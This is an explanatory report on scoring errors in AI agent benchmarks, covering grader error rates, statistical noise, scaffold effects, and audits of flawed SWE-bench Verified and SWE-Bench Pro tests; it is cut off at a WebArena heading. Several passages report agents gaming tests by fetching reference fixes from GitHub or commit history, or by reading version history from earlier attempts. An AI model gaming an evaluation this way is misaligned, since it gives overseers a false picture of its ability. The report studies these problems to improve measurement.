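# Scoring errors and unequal comparisons in AI agent benchmarks

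## How an agent gets its benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it use tools over many steps, for example to read files, run commands, click through websites or change database records. This program, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and loop, is called the scaffold, or the harness in many papers. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check for each. An agent's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes, and leaderboards rank agents by this percentage. A developer who reports the highest score so far on a benchmark is making a state-of-the-art claim.

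Such a claim depends on the check being right nearly every time and on the agents in the table having worked under the same conditions. Neither is safe to assume, even if nobody cheats.

### One coding task from start to finish

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, is a convenient example because its makers document every stage. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took its 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss code. Each task starts from an issue, usually a user's bug report, that a developer later fixed. The developer's change to the code is the reference solution, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, also called the gold patch in coding benchmarks. The tests that came with the change become the grader, the part of a benchmark that marks an attempt as pass or fail. A task stayed in the set only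 if at least one of these tests failed on the old code and passed on the new. In other benchmarks, the grader may be a rule that matches text, a check on the state of a database, or a second language model acting as judge.

The agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The agent does not get the tests. The evaluation harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records the result. It places the code in a container, an isolated environment with the right versions of everything the project needs.

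The scaffold then sends the model a system prompt, the issue and a description of the tools. The model responds with an action, such as a command that searches for a function name. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it is finished or the run hits a limit. The step-by-step record of the run is called the trajectory.

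Scaffolds differ a good deal. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops when the conversation is too long for the model to take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode provide separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, put long instructions before every step, and compress the conversation when it gets too long.

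The agent's final output is a patch, a short text listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. The sample patch in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* changes one line of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, so that the code catches one more type of error. The evaluation harness applies the patch to the original code and runs the developer's tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass (a median of 51 per task) still does. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that the protocol treats a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and no valid patch at all as the same failure.

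The stored result has more categories than pass and fail. "Resolved" means that the required tests passed, and "unresolved" means that the tests ran but did not all pass. An attempt can also end as an empty patch, in which case nothing runs, or as an error, which means that there is no verdict because the patch did not apply, the container did not start, or the run timed out. The leaderboard row leaves out most of this detail and gives resolved tasks as a percentage of all tasks, so empty patches and errors lower the score as much as failed tests do.

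Evaluations differ in how they treat trials ruined by infrastructure faults. Liu and Han excluded these trials from the denominator, while SWE-bench, according to its guide, tallies likely infrastructure failures but never removes them from the total. Both conventions are defensible, but scores computed under different conventions are not directly comparable.

The guide also warns that the evaluation harness stores each verdict under the run name and task name, so anyone who improves a patch and grades it again under the same run name gets the old verdict back.

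### Why this breaks more easily than a multiple-choice test

A program grades a multiple-choice answer by comparing one letter with another. The answer key may contain mistakes, but someone only has to check it once. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) contrasts this with agent evaluation. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), who wrote a checklist for benchmark builders, give two reasons agent tasks are harder to grade. The task needs a working environment with tools, and the outcome has no fixed form. It may be code, an edited file, a free-text reply or a changed database.

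The grader has to recognise correct solutions that nobody wrote down beforehand. In SWE-bench, a model may solve an issue differently from the developer, which Jimenez and colleagues list among the benchmark's strengths. But the developer wrote the tests to go with one particular solution.

The test environment can itself distort a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes internal tests in which Claude got an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The environment can also lower a score, as when a machine runs short of memory and several attempts fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the output of a pipeline in which the task, the recording of the trajectory, the scoring and the reporting can each go wrong separately.

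Wrong verdicts are either false failures or false passes. A false failure is a correct attempt that the grader marks as failed, or that the evaluation harness records as failed without grading it. A false pass is a wrong or empty attempt that the grader marks as passed. False failures occur even in new benchmarks whose builders look for them. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports that its contributors and reviewers read 168 agent runs and found nine that the grader had wrongly failed.

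### What grading errors do to a score

Let p be the agent's true success rate, f the share of its correct attempts that the grader rejects, and g the share of its wrong attempts that the grader accepts. Of the correct attempts, a share 1 − f survives grading. Of the wrong ones, a share g slips through. The observed score s is the sum:

s = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Multiplying out gives s = g + (1 − f − g)p, so an agent that never succeeds scores g and a perfect agent scores 1 − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the score is too high when p is below g/(f + g) and too low when p is above it. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, this threshold is 75%. False failures matter more as agents improve. At f = 10%, they lower the score of an agent with a true success rate of 20% by two percentage points,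 and that of an agent with a true rate of 90% by nine.

Now take two agents, A and B, and suppose that f and g are the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other, the g in front cancels and

s(A) − s(B) = (1 − f − g) × (p(A) − p(B))

If a grader's error rates f and g are the same for every agent, the gap between two agents' scores shrinks to 1 − f − g times its true size. Their order holds as long as f and g add up to less than 1, which is true of any grader that does better than chance. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains the same result for medical trials with a yes-or-no outcome. If misclassification is equally common in the treated and untreated groups, the measured effect of the treatment moves towards zero.

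If the error rates differ between agents, the scores can rank them in the wrong order. In an invented example, agent A truly solves 60% of the tasks and agent B 55%. The grader never accepts wrong work, so g is 0, but it rejects 20% of A's correct attempts and only 5% of B's. A's score is 0.60 × 0.80, or 48%, and B's is 0.55 × 0.95, or about 52%. B scores about four points higher even though A is five points better. If f were 20% for both, A would score 48% and B 44%, which is the right order. With B's figures unchanged, B scores higher whenever the grader rejects more than about 13% of A's correct attempts.

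When a grader treats two agents differently, it is usually because they have different habits. Anthropic describes a case from METR, an independent evaluator. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required it to exceed the threshold, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. The scaffold can also cause the difference. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two of its three scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program for running JavaScript, from the one the grader used. As a result, 13 attempts were lost when the grader crashed after the agent had rebuilt a component. That is only about one in 300 attempts under those two scaffolds, but no attempts were lost this way under the third.

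Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judge errors reversed the ranking of two real models, though on exam questions rather than agent tasks. On the biology part of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but when two judge models graded the answers, Gemma came out 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were far less accurate on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. For one of them, the factor 1 − f − g was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than guessing.

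In principle, one can correct the score by solving the formula for p, which gives p = (s − g)/(1 − f − g). Lee and colleagues trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. To estimate f and g, people have to re-check a sample of verdicts. In Fiedler's biology case, applying one estimated pair of error rates to both models widened the gap in the wrong direction, to 33 and 22 points. Each agent therefore needs its own re-checked sample, so the labelling cost rises with every agent in the table.

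Published audits seldom give f directly. FrontierPhysics's nine in 168 is a share of all attempts, and Dong and colleagues report wrong verdicts as a share of recorded failures. That second share can be converted to f if the agent's score is known. Suppose an agent scores 50%, a tenth of its recorded failures were really successes, and none of its passes were false. Of every 100 attempts, 55 were correct and 5 of those were marked as failures, so f is about 9%. For an agent that scores 80%, the same audit result implies an f of about 2.4%. It is even harder to infer f from a grader's overall accuracy. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared two automatic graders with no clear difference on a standard combined measure of accuracy, but one rejected about 45 more correct items than the other per pass through the data.

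### A right verdict on the wrong ability

The discussion so far concerns what Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity, meaning that the verdict matches whether the attempt succeeded. They distinguish it from task validity, which holds when an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The formula does not measure task validity, so even when f and g are both zero and the reported score equals p, p may be a poor measure of that ability.

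Early on, Liu and Han gave agents access to the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developer's actual fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. A copied patch is correct and deserves its pass, but it isn't evidence that the model can repair software. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection. This is an example of contamination, a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers during training or the test.

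Poor task validity can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that ask for a script without giving a file path, although the tests look for it in one particular place. The result could also be called a false failure, since the script may work. The two kinds of validity overlap in such cases, and it matters little which one the problem is assigned to.

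### How much of a gap is chance

Even a perfect grader leaves luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. The standard error of a pass rate s on n tasks, the typical distance between the score and the rate over the whole pool, is then

√(s(1 − s)/n)

A score of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points on 500 tasks and about 6.8 points on 41 tasks. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so it runs from about 71% to 79% for the first score and from about 62% to 88% for the second. These standard errors are probably too low for a benchmark like SWE-bench, whose tasks come in groups from the same few projects. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

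Adding tasks reduces the standard error but does not change f or g, so agent A would still lose the twelve points above with 50,000 tasks.

When two agents are tested on separate sets of tasks, the squared standard error of the gap between their scores is the sum of their squared standard errors. If they score 77% and 73% on 500 tasks each, the standard error of the gap is 2.7 points, so a four-point gap is well within the range of chance. If both agents worked on the same 500 tasks, subtracting their results task by task gives a more precise estimate. A hard task is usually hard for both, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. Only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails contribute to the gap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the value in Miller's illustration, the standard error falls to 1.9 points,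 and the same four-point gap just clears the usual threshold for significance. This method requires only that results be published per task.

An agent's score also varies from one run to the next. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, ran one unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human annotators had checked, and the scores varied by up to six points. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, and may be a particularly effective way to make comparisons more precise. In paired comparisons on a mathematics benchmark, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the noise from the choice of questions was typically less than half the noise from repeated answers. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks they would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of a dozen points, and that with 445 tasks they would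 have an 80% chance of detecting one of about five points.

### What has to be equal

If the gap is larger than chance would explain, it can be credited to the model only if everything else was the same. Crediting it to a new method, such as a better scaffold, requires that everything except the method was the same, including the model.

| Condition | What a difference can do |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Subsets differ in difficulty. In Liu and Han's tests Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 81% of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 94% of the 447 others, in the same scaffold. |
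| Grader version | A corrected grader gives new verdicts on old work. Re-grading, which means scoring saved attempts again without rerunning the agent, puts old and new entries on one footing. |
| Prompt | A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples and a zero-shot prompt has none. The examples can give away the expected format or the method. |
| Scaffold | It controls what the model sees, what it can do and when it has to stop. |
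| Model version and effort | Providers update models under similar names, and many let the user set how long the model reasons. |
| Attempts | An agent that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. |
| Tools | With web access an agent may find the answer instead of working it out. |
| Machine | Too little memory or too short a time limit ends attempts that would have succeeded elsewhere. |

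The factors in the last row can also affect the score. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, the company AI21 went through more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs and found that container allocation, run scheduling and the random seed all materially affected the pass rate, with model and scaffold fixed.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model on long tasks, among models of similar strength. They point out that six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5 goes from 45.9% in that scaffold to 55.4% in Claude Code.

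Later experiments with tighter controls do not support this as a general rule. Liu and Han tested seven models with three scaffolds and repeated the runs. No scaffold consistently scored highest, and changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. Many of the larger gaps in the literature come from single runs, and some reflect how well the scaffold was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one scaffold that went from 19.1% to 73.4% with a better connection.

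The exceptions should worry readers of leaderboards. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by eight to nine points, apparently because it does not continue a reply that gets cut off at the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Effects that large can reorder a leaderboard, and nobody can predict their direction from results with another model. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a sensible remedy, even if their thesis is too strong. They propose running every model either in one disclosed scaffold or in several, with scores reported for every combination.

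One view of the SWE-bench leaderboard runs every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The benchmark's maintainers caution that even these results are not necessarily comparable between releases 1.x and 2.x of the scaffold, because 2.x changed how a model issues its commands.

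## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: tests that reject correct code

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation that July. Both times, its reviewers had found many tasks whose tests reject correct patches.

### From a merged fix to a hidden test

Jimenez and colleagues assembled the SWE-bench tasks automatically from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They kept those that the project's maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then dropped any that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

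No one compared the tests with the issue at any stage. A test may therefore check for error message wording that the developer and the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees, or check whether the code fixes a second bug that the developer fixed along the way.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a `copy` argument but ignored it. The developers decided to phase the argument out, so their test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, including the version numbers. An agent fails if it makes the argument work instead, or if it writes a sensible warning in different words.

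OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench tried to remove such tasks by hand. They hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 random tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task rated 2 or higher, so one reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and to the issue text in 38.3%. With other problems included, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks.

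That left roughly 540 tasks, from which OpenAI chose 500. It included as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random. On the new set, the best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks, not just hard ones.

### The February 2026 audit

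By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models, OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had material flaws in the tests or the description.

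In 49 of the audited problems (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and accepted the requested behaviour only if the code implemented it in one particular way. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that nobody requested. The other seven flawed problems fitted neither description.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. It concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user opened an issue asking for Pyreverse to read type hints, so that an argument declared as text would appear in the diagram as `a : String`. The developer's fix added a helper function, and the test file imports it by its name, `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue. If an agent calls its helper something else, the import fails, Python stops loading the file and none of its tests run. The agent then fails the task even if its diagram is exactly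 what the user wanted.

OpenAI's example of wide tests is sympy-18199. The SymPy function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function leaves out the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others, and extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often restored that root correctly but failed the tests for work the description did not mention.

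One likely reason these tasks passed three reviewers each is that the reviewers had only the text of the tasks, without any strong agent's failed attempts to look at. No agent in 2024 could write reasonable solutions to the harder tasks. When Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, later searched its own benchmark for flaws, a model that read failed runs flagged 39 tasks that a comparison of instructions, tests and reference solutions had missed. The company's paper *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that some defects show up only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

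### An 84% ceiling and a 97% score

Suppose an agent solves every problem in SWE-bench Verified except the 82 flawed ones, where it cannot guess what the tests want. Its score is then

(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was just under this figure, and the ceiling seemed to explain why progress had slowed. Agents have since scored above it. The September 2026 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had called flawed.

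This is possible because a flawed test still accepts a solution that matches the developer's. An agent may match it by remembering the developer's fix or by working out what the developer would have done.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had considered almost impossible. It also has direct evidence that the model recalled material from its training. In the task django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes the parameter's name, a guess that it was added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and the conclusion that the hidden tests will check for it.

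The model in this example could have learned of `edit_only` from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark, and a programmer who had used a later version of Django might also know it. But the task is supposed to reproduce the situation when the user reported the bug, and a programmer fixing it then could not have known about `edit_only`. Contamination can therefore let an agent pass an underspecified test, and a model trained on more of the project's later history has an advantage that has little to do with repairing code.

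OpenAI then tested how much models from three companies had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task, and had it prompt another model for up to 15 turns to draw out details. GPT-5.2 needed only part of one sentence to produce the core of the fix for another Django task, including the right method and condition. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID to reproduce details of the issue and the changed line of code. Since GPT-5 had the answers, its prompts could have leaked them, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

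These probes show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many passes came from memory, because OpenAI did not publish a rate. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it is plausible but goes further than the published evidence.

Agents must pass some of these tests by inferring requirements that the task doesn't state. They read the surrounding code and follow its conventions, and their default choices often resemble a developer's. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that go beyond what the task says. Among the tasks that human reviewers had cleared and nearly every leading agent solved, the models flagged four that depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the order of a list or the exact text of an error. The agents that solved these tasks had made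 the choice the tests expected.

Good guessing alone does not seem to explain the best results on the flagged tasks. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the latest from February 2026, solved on average 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the rest. They flagged 26 of the 45 tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, and the average submission solved only 16% of those 26. On Vals AI's list, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 and GPT-5.6 Sol missed one. An agent with a 90% chance of guessing right on each of the 26 flagged tasks would solve all of them only about 6% of the time. This calculation is only suggestive, because some of the flags may be wrong and DeepSeek's result is the best of 88 on these tasks.

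Agents may also have looked up the answers, as DeepSeek and Qwen models did in Liu and Han's tests when given web access. Vals AI describes its machines as isolated cloud sandboxes but does not say whether the agents could access the internet.

Repairs to the benchmark explain much less. The research group Epoch AI says on its SWE-bench Verified page that the benchmark's developers have fixed many tasks that did not run reliably. Epoch AI leaves out 16 such tasks in its own tests and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The faults it describes are also of a different kind, such as incompatible software versions or tests that need a network connection, and fixing them would not help an agent know that it must name its function `get_annotation`.

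OpenAI's engineers may have been too quick to call problems flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the maximum score between 90% and 95%. The leading agents have passed that too.

Memory and inference remain the main possible explanations, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the hidden details with only the issue in view, asking again with the project's code in view, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can supply an arbitrary function name without seeing any of the code almost certainly remembers the name.

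### Correct patches among the failures

OpenAI's auditors looked only at problems that o3 found difficult, where one would expect more flawed tests, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit alone shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, about 16%, are flawed. It also could not reveal wrong patches that pass, the subject of UTBoost and similar projects, because it left out the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

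Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the text of each task and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks that humans had already judged, most of them clear cases, this procedure caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The share rises with difficulty, from 13% of tasks that take less than 15 minutes to 58% of those that take more than an hour. OpenAI had deliberately kept the long tasks, so its 2024 selection probably included more flawed tests than a random draw from the surviving tasks would have.

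A flag is only a judgment about a task's text, so Aggarwal and Hu also re-graded old patches. They collected 2,186 patches for flagged tasks from the 30 leading submissions. Each patch had failed the tests for the fix but had broken nothing else. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests where they required more than the issue described. Each loosened version still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the developer's fix and the patches that had passed before. Under the new tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

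In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked pylint to stop storing data in a hidden folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard. The issue names the folder that the standard prescribes, but the developer put the data in the cache folder instead, and the test requires the cache folder. None of the 30 submissions passed the original test, but all 30 passed when Aggarwal and Hu re-graded the patches.

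Loosening a test lets more patches pass whether or not the original test was unfair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected had missed a related case that the original test was right to check. The 61% must therefore include some wrong patches. For example, the loosened pylint test would also accept a folder that the issue gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their corrected scores as upper bounds.

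If every such patch counts as a success, each of the 30 submissions gains between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 submissions change rank. The share of correct attempts that the grader rejects (f in the previous section) would be about 8% for the least affected submission and 14% for the most affected. That difference is large enough to change which of two agents scores higher. An agent called JoyCode led GPT-5.2 running in mini-SWE-agent by 74.6% to 71.8% under the original tests, but trails it by 81.2% to 83.8% under the loosened ones.

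### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro with these problems in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with 731 of the tasks public. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects whose licences make commercial reuse of the code legally awkward.

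To prevent false failures, Scale AI's staff rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. Where the tests expect new functions or classes, the agent also gets their names, which would have prevented the failure in pylint-4551. In runs with a cap on steps and cost, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. But a list of requirements also helps an agent plan its work, which may explain some of the drop.

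In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. It acknowledged that the benchmark was imperfect, but its probes had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution. Five months later it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and attempted solutions for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two results as about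 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among them would add to these counts.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests, its new name for narrow tests, insist on details of the code that the task does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a reader could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had previously called these wide tests.
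- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue: the task asks for one space and the test expects two.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluation, because tests from real pull requests check one specific change and were never meant to judge every possible solution.

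### How agents reached 80% on a benchmark with 30% broken

According to OpenAI, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agent-assisted count of broken tasks and 65.9% by the engineers' count.

Some "broken" tasks are easier to pass, however, because their tests have low coverage. These make up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Counting them as solvable raises the two ceilings to about 77% and 75%. An agent at 80.3% has solved 587 tasks, so it must still have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests or prompts are unfair to it by the agent-assisted review's count, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

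These passes may have the same explanations as those on SWE-bench Verified. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts some, and an agent that knows the project well will sometimes write one that passes. Memorisation probably helps too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes footnotes from launch announcements in which OpenAI and Anthropic concede signs of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro. Some agents also copied the fix from GitHub or the project's commit history.

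The size of the 57-point rise that OpenAI cites as progress by frontier models is also misleading because the run limits changed. The 23.3% score is from GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs that Deng and colleagues stopped after 50 steps or $2. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page uses runs with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under the tight limits and 42.7% under the loose ones, a 25-point gain that is large relative to the rise OpenAI cites.

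### Scale AI's repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which Scale AI researchers published with the company Reflection AI in October 2026, is the closest Scale AI has come to replying to OpenAI. It cites OpenAI's estimate but does not dispute it. The team reviewed all 731 tasks and had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the suspicious ones. It then repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the benchmark.

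| Main defect | Repaired | Dropped | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task is easier than intended |
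| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

Scale AI's 66% and OpenAI's 30% count different things. About half of Scale AI's total is faults in the grading setup, and many of the repairs for these faults only restricted a script to the relevant tests so that it would not run out of memory or time. Mismatches between tests and instructions, plus weak tests, account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's lower figure.

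Scale AI's engineers added the missing requirement to the instructions instead of loosening the tests as Aggarwal and Hu had. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac and, if it could not read an application's name, use the name of its folder. Agents reported `Sample.app`, which seemed to follow the instructions, but the test required `Sample`. The engineers added a phrase about removing the `.app` ending, and all five systems they tried then solved the task, which none had solved before. To check such edits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. Scale AI released the edit only if that solution passed.

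This result also bears on the 97% score. The engineers repaired 27 instructions, 18 of them for tasks that every agent setup had failed in the earlier runs. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The earlier setups included Claude Opus 5, which tops Vals AI's list for SWE-bench Verified. It could write the code, but the original instructions did not state the requirement. SWE-bench Verified is older and uses better-known projects, so the contrast is some evidence that memorization accounts for a good part of the high scores there.

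On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the weakest of eleven systems scores 87.2%. Adding hidden requirements to the instructions makes the grading fairer, but it also changes the task, because the agent now follows a detailed specification and has less to work out for itself. Scale AI's researchers acknowledge that the repairs cannot undo contamination, because the solutions to the tasks were public before the developers trained these models.

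### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI sells coding agents, and its scores on both benchmarks affect its sales. It stood to gain from finding SWE-Bench Pro flawed. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on that benchmark and between 64 and 84 on others. When the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding agent index, Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

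OpenAI's audits are also hard to check because, as Ganhotra points out, it published its findings both times but not the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders can examine the few examples it chose, but they cannot tell which 82 or 200 tasks it means, so they cannot score agents on only the rest.

Others have reached results similar to OpenAI's, so the objection is weaker than it would be if OpenAI's audit were the only evidence. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026, a month before the audit, because agents were copying answers. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two judges on the 731 public tasks and flagged 35% as overspecified, though they could not measure how often the judges are wrong on this benchmark. They also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a project whose team collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.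 Scale AI, which had the strongest reason to defend the benchmark, changed or dropped more tasks than OpenAI had called broken. OpenAI's own record also counts against the objection, since it had helped build SWE-bench Verified and had recommended that everyone use SWE-Bench Pro.

Artificial Analysis chose DeepSWE as the replacement. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, much as OpenAI recommends. *TestJack* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, nevertheless classes the prompts of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) as underspecified. A vague prompt causes a false failure only if the tests reject code that follows a reasonable reading of it. In one of the DeepSWE tasks that the study examines closely, the prompt can be read in two ways, but the official tests check only a case in which both readings give the same result.

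## WebArena and OSWorld: checkers that miss valid answers

Agents that use websites and desktop programs rarely produce anything a test suite could run, so graders check the agent's reply, the page it ended on, or the changes it made to a database or computer. These graders sometimes fail correct work and sometimes pass incorrect work. On WebArena, a widely used web benchmark, a manual re-check of four models' runs found about three times as many false failures as false passes.

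### What the checkers look at

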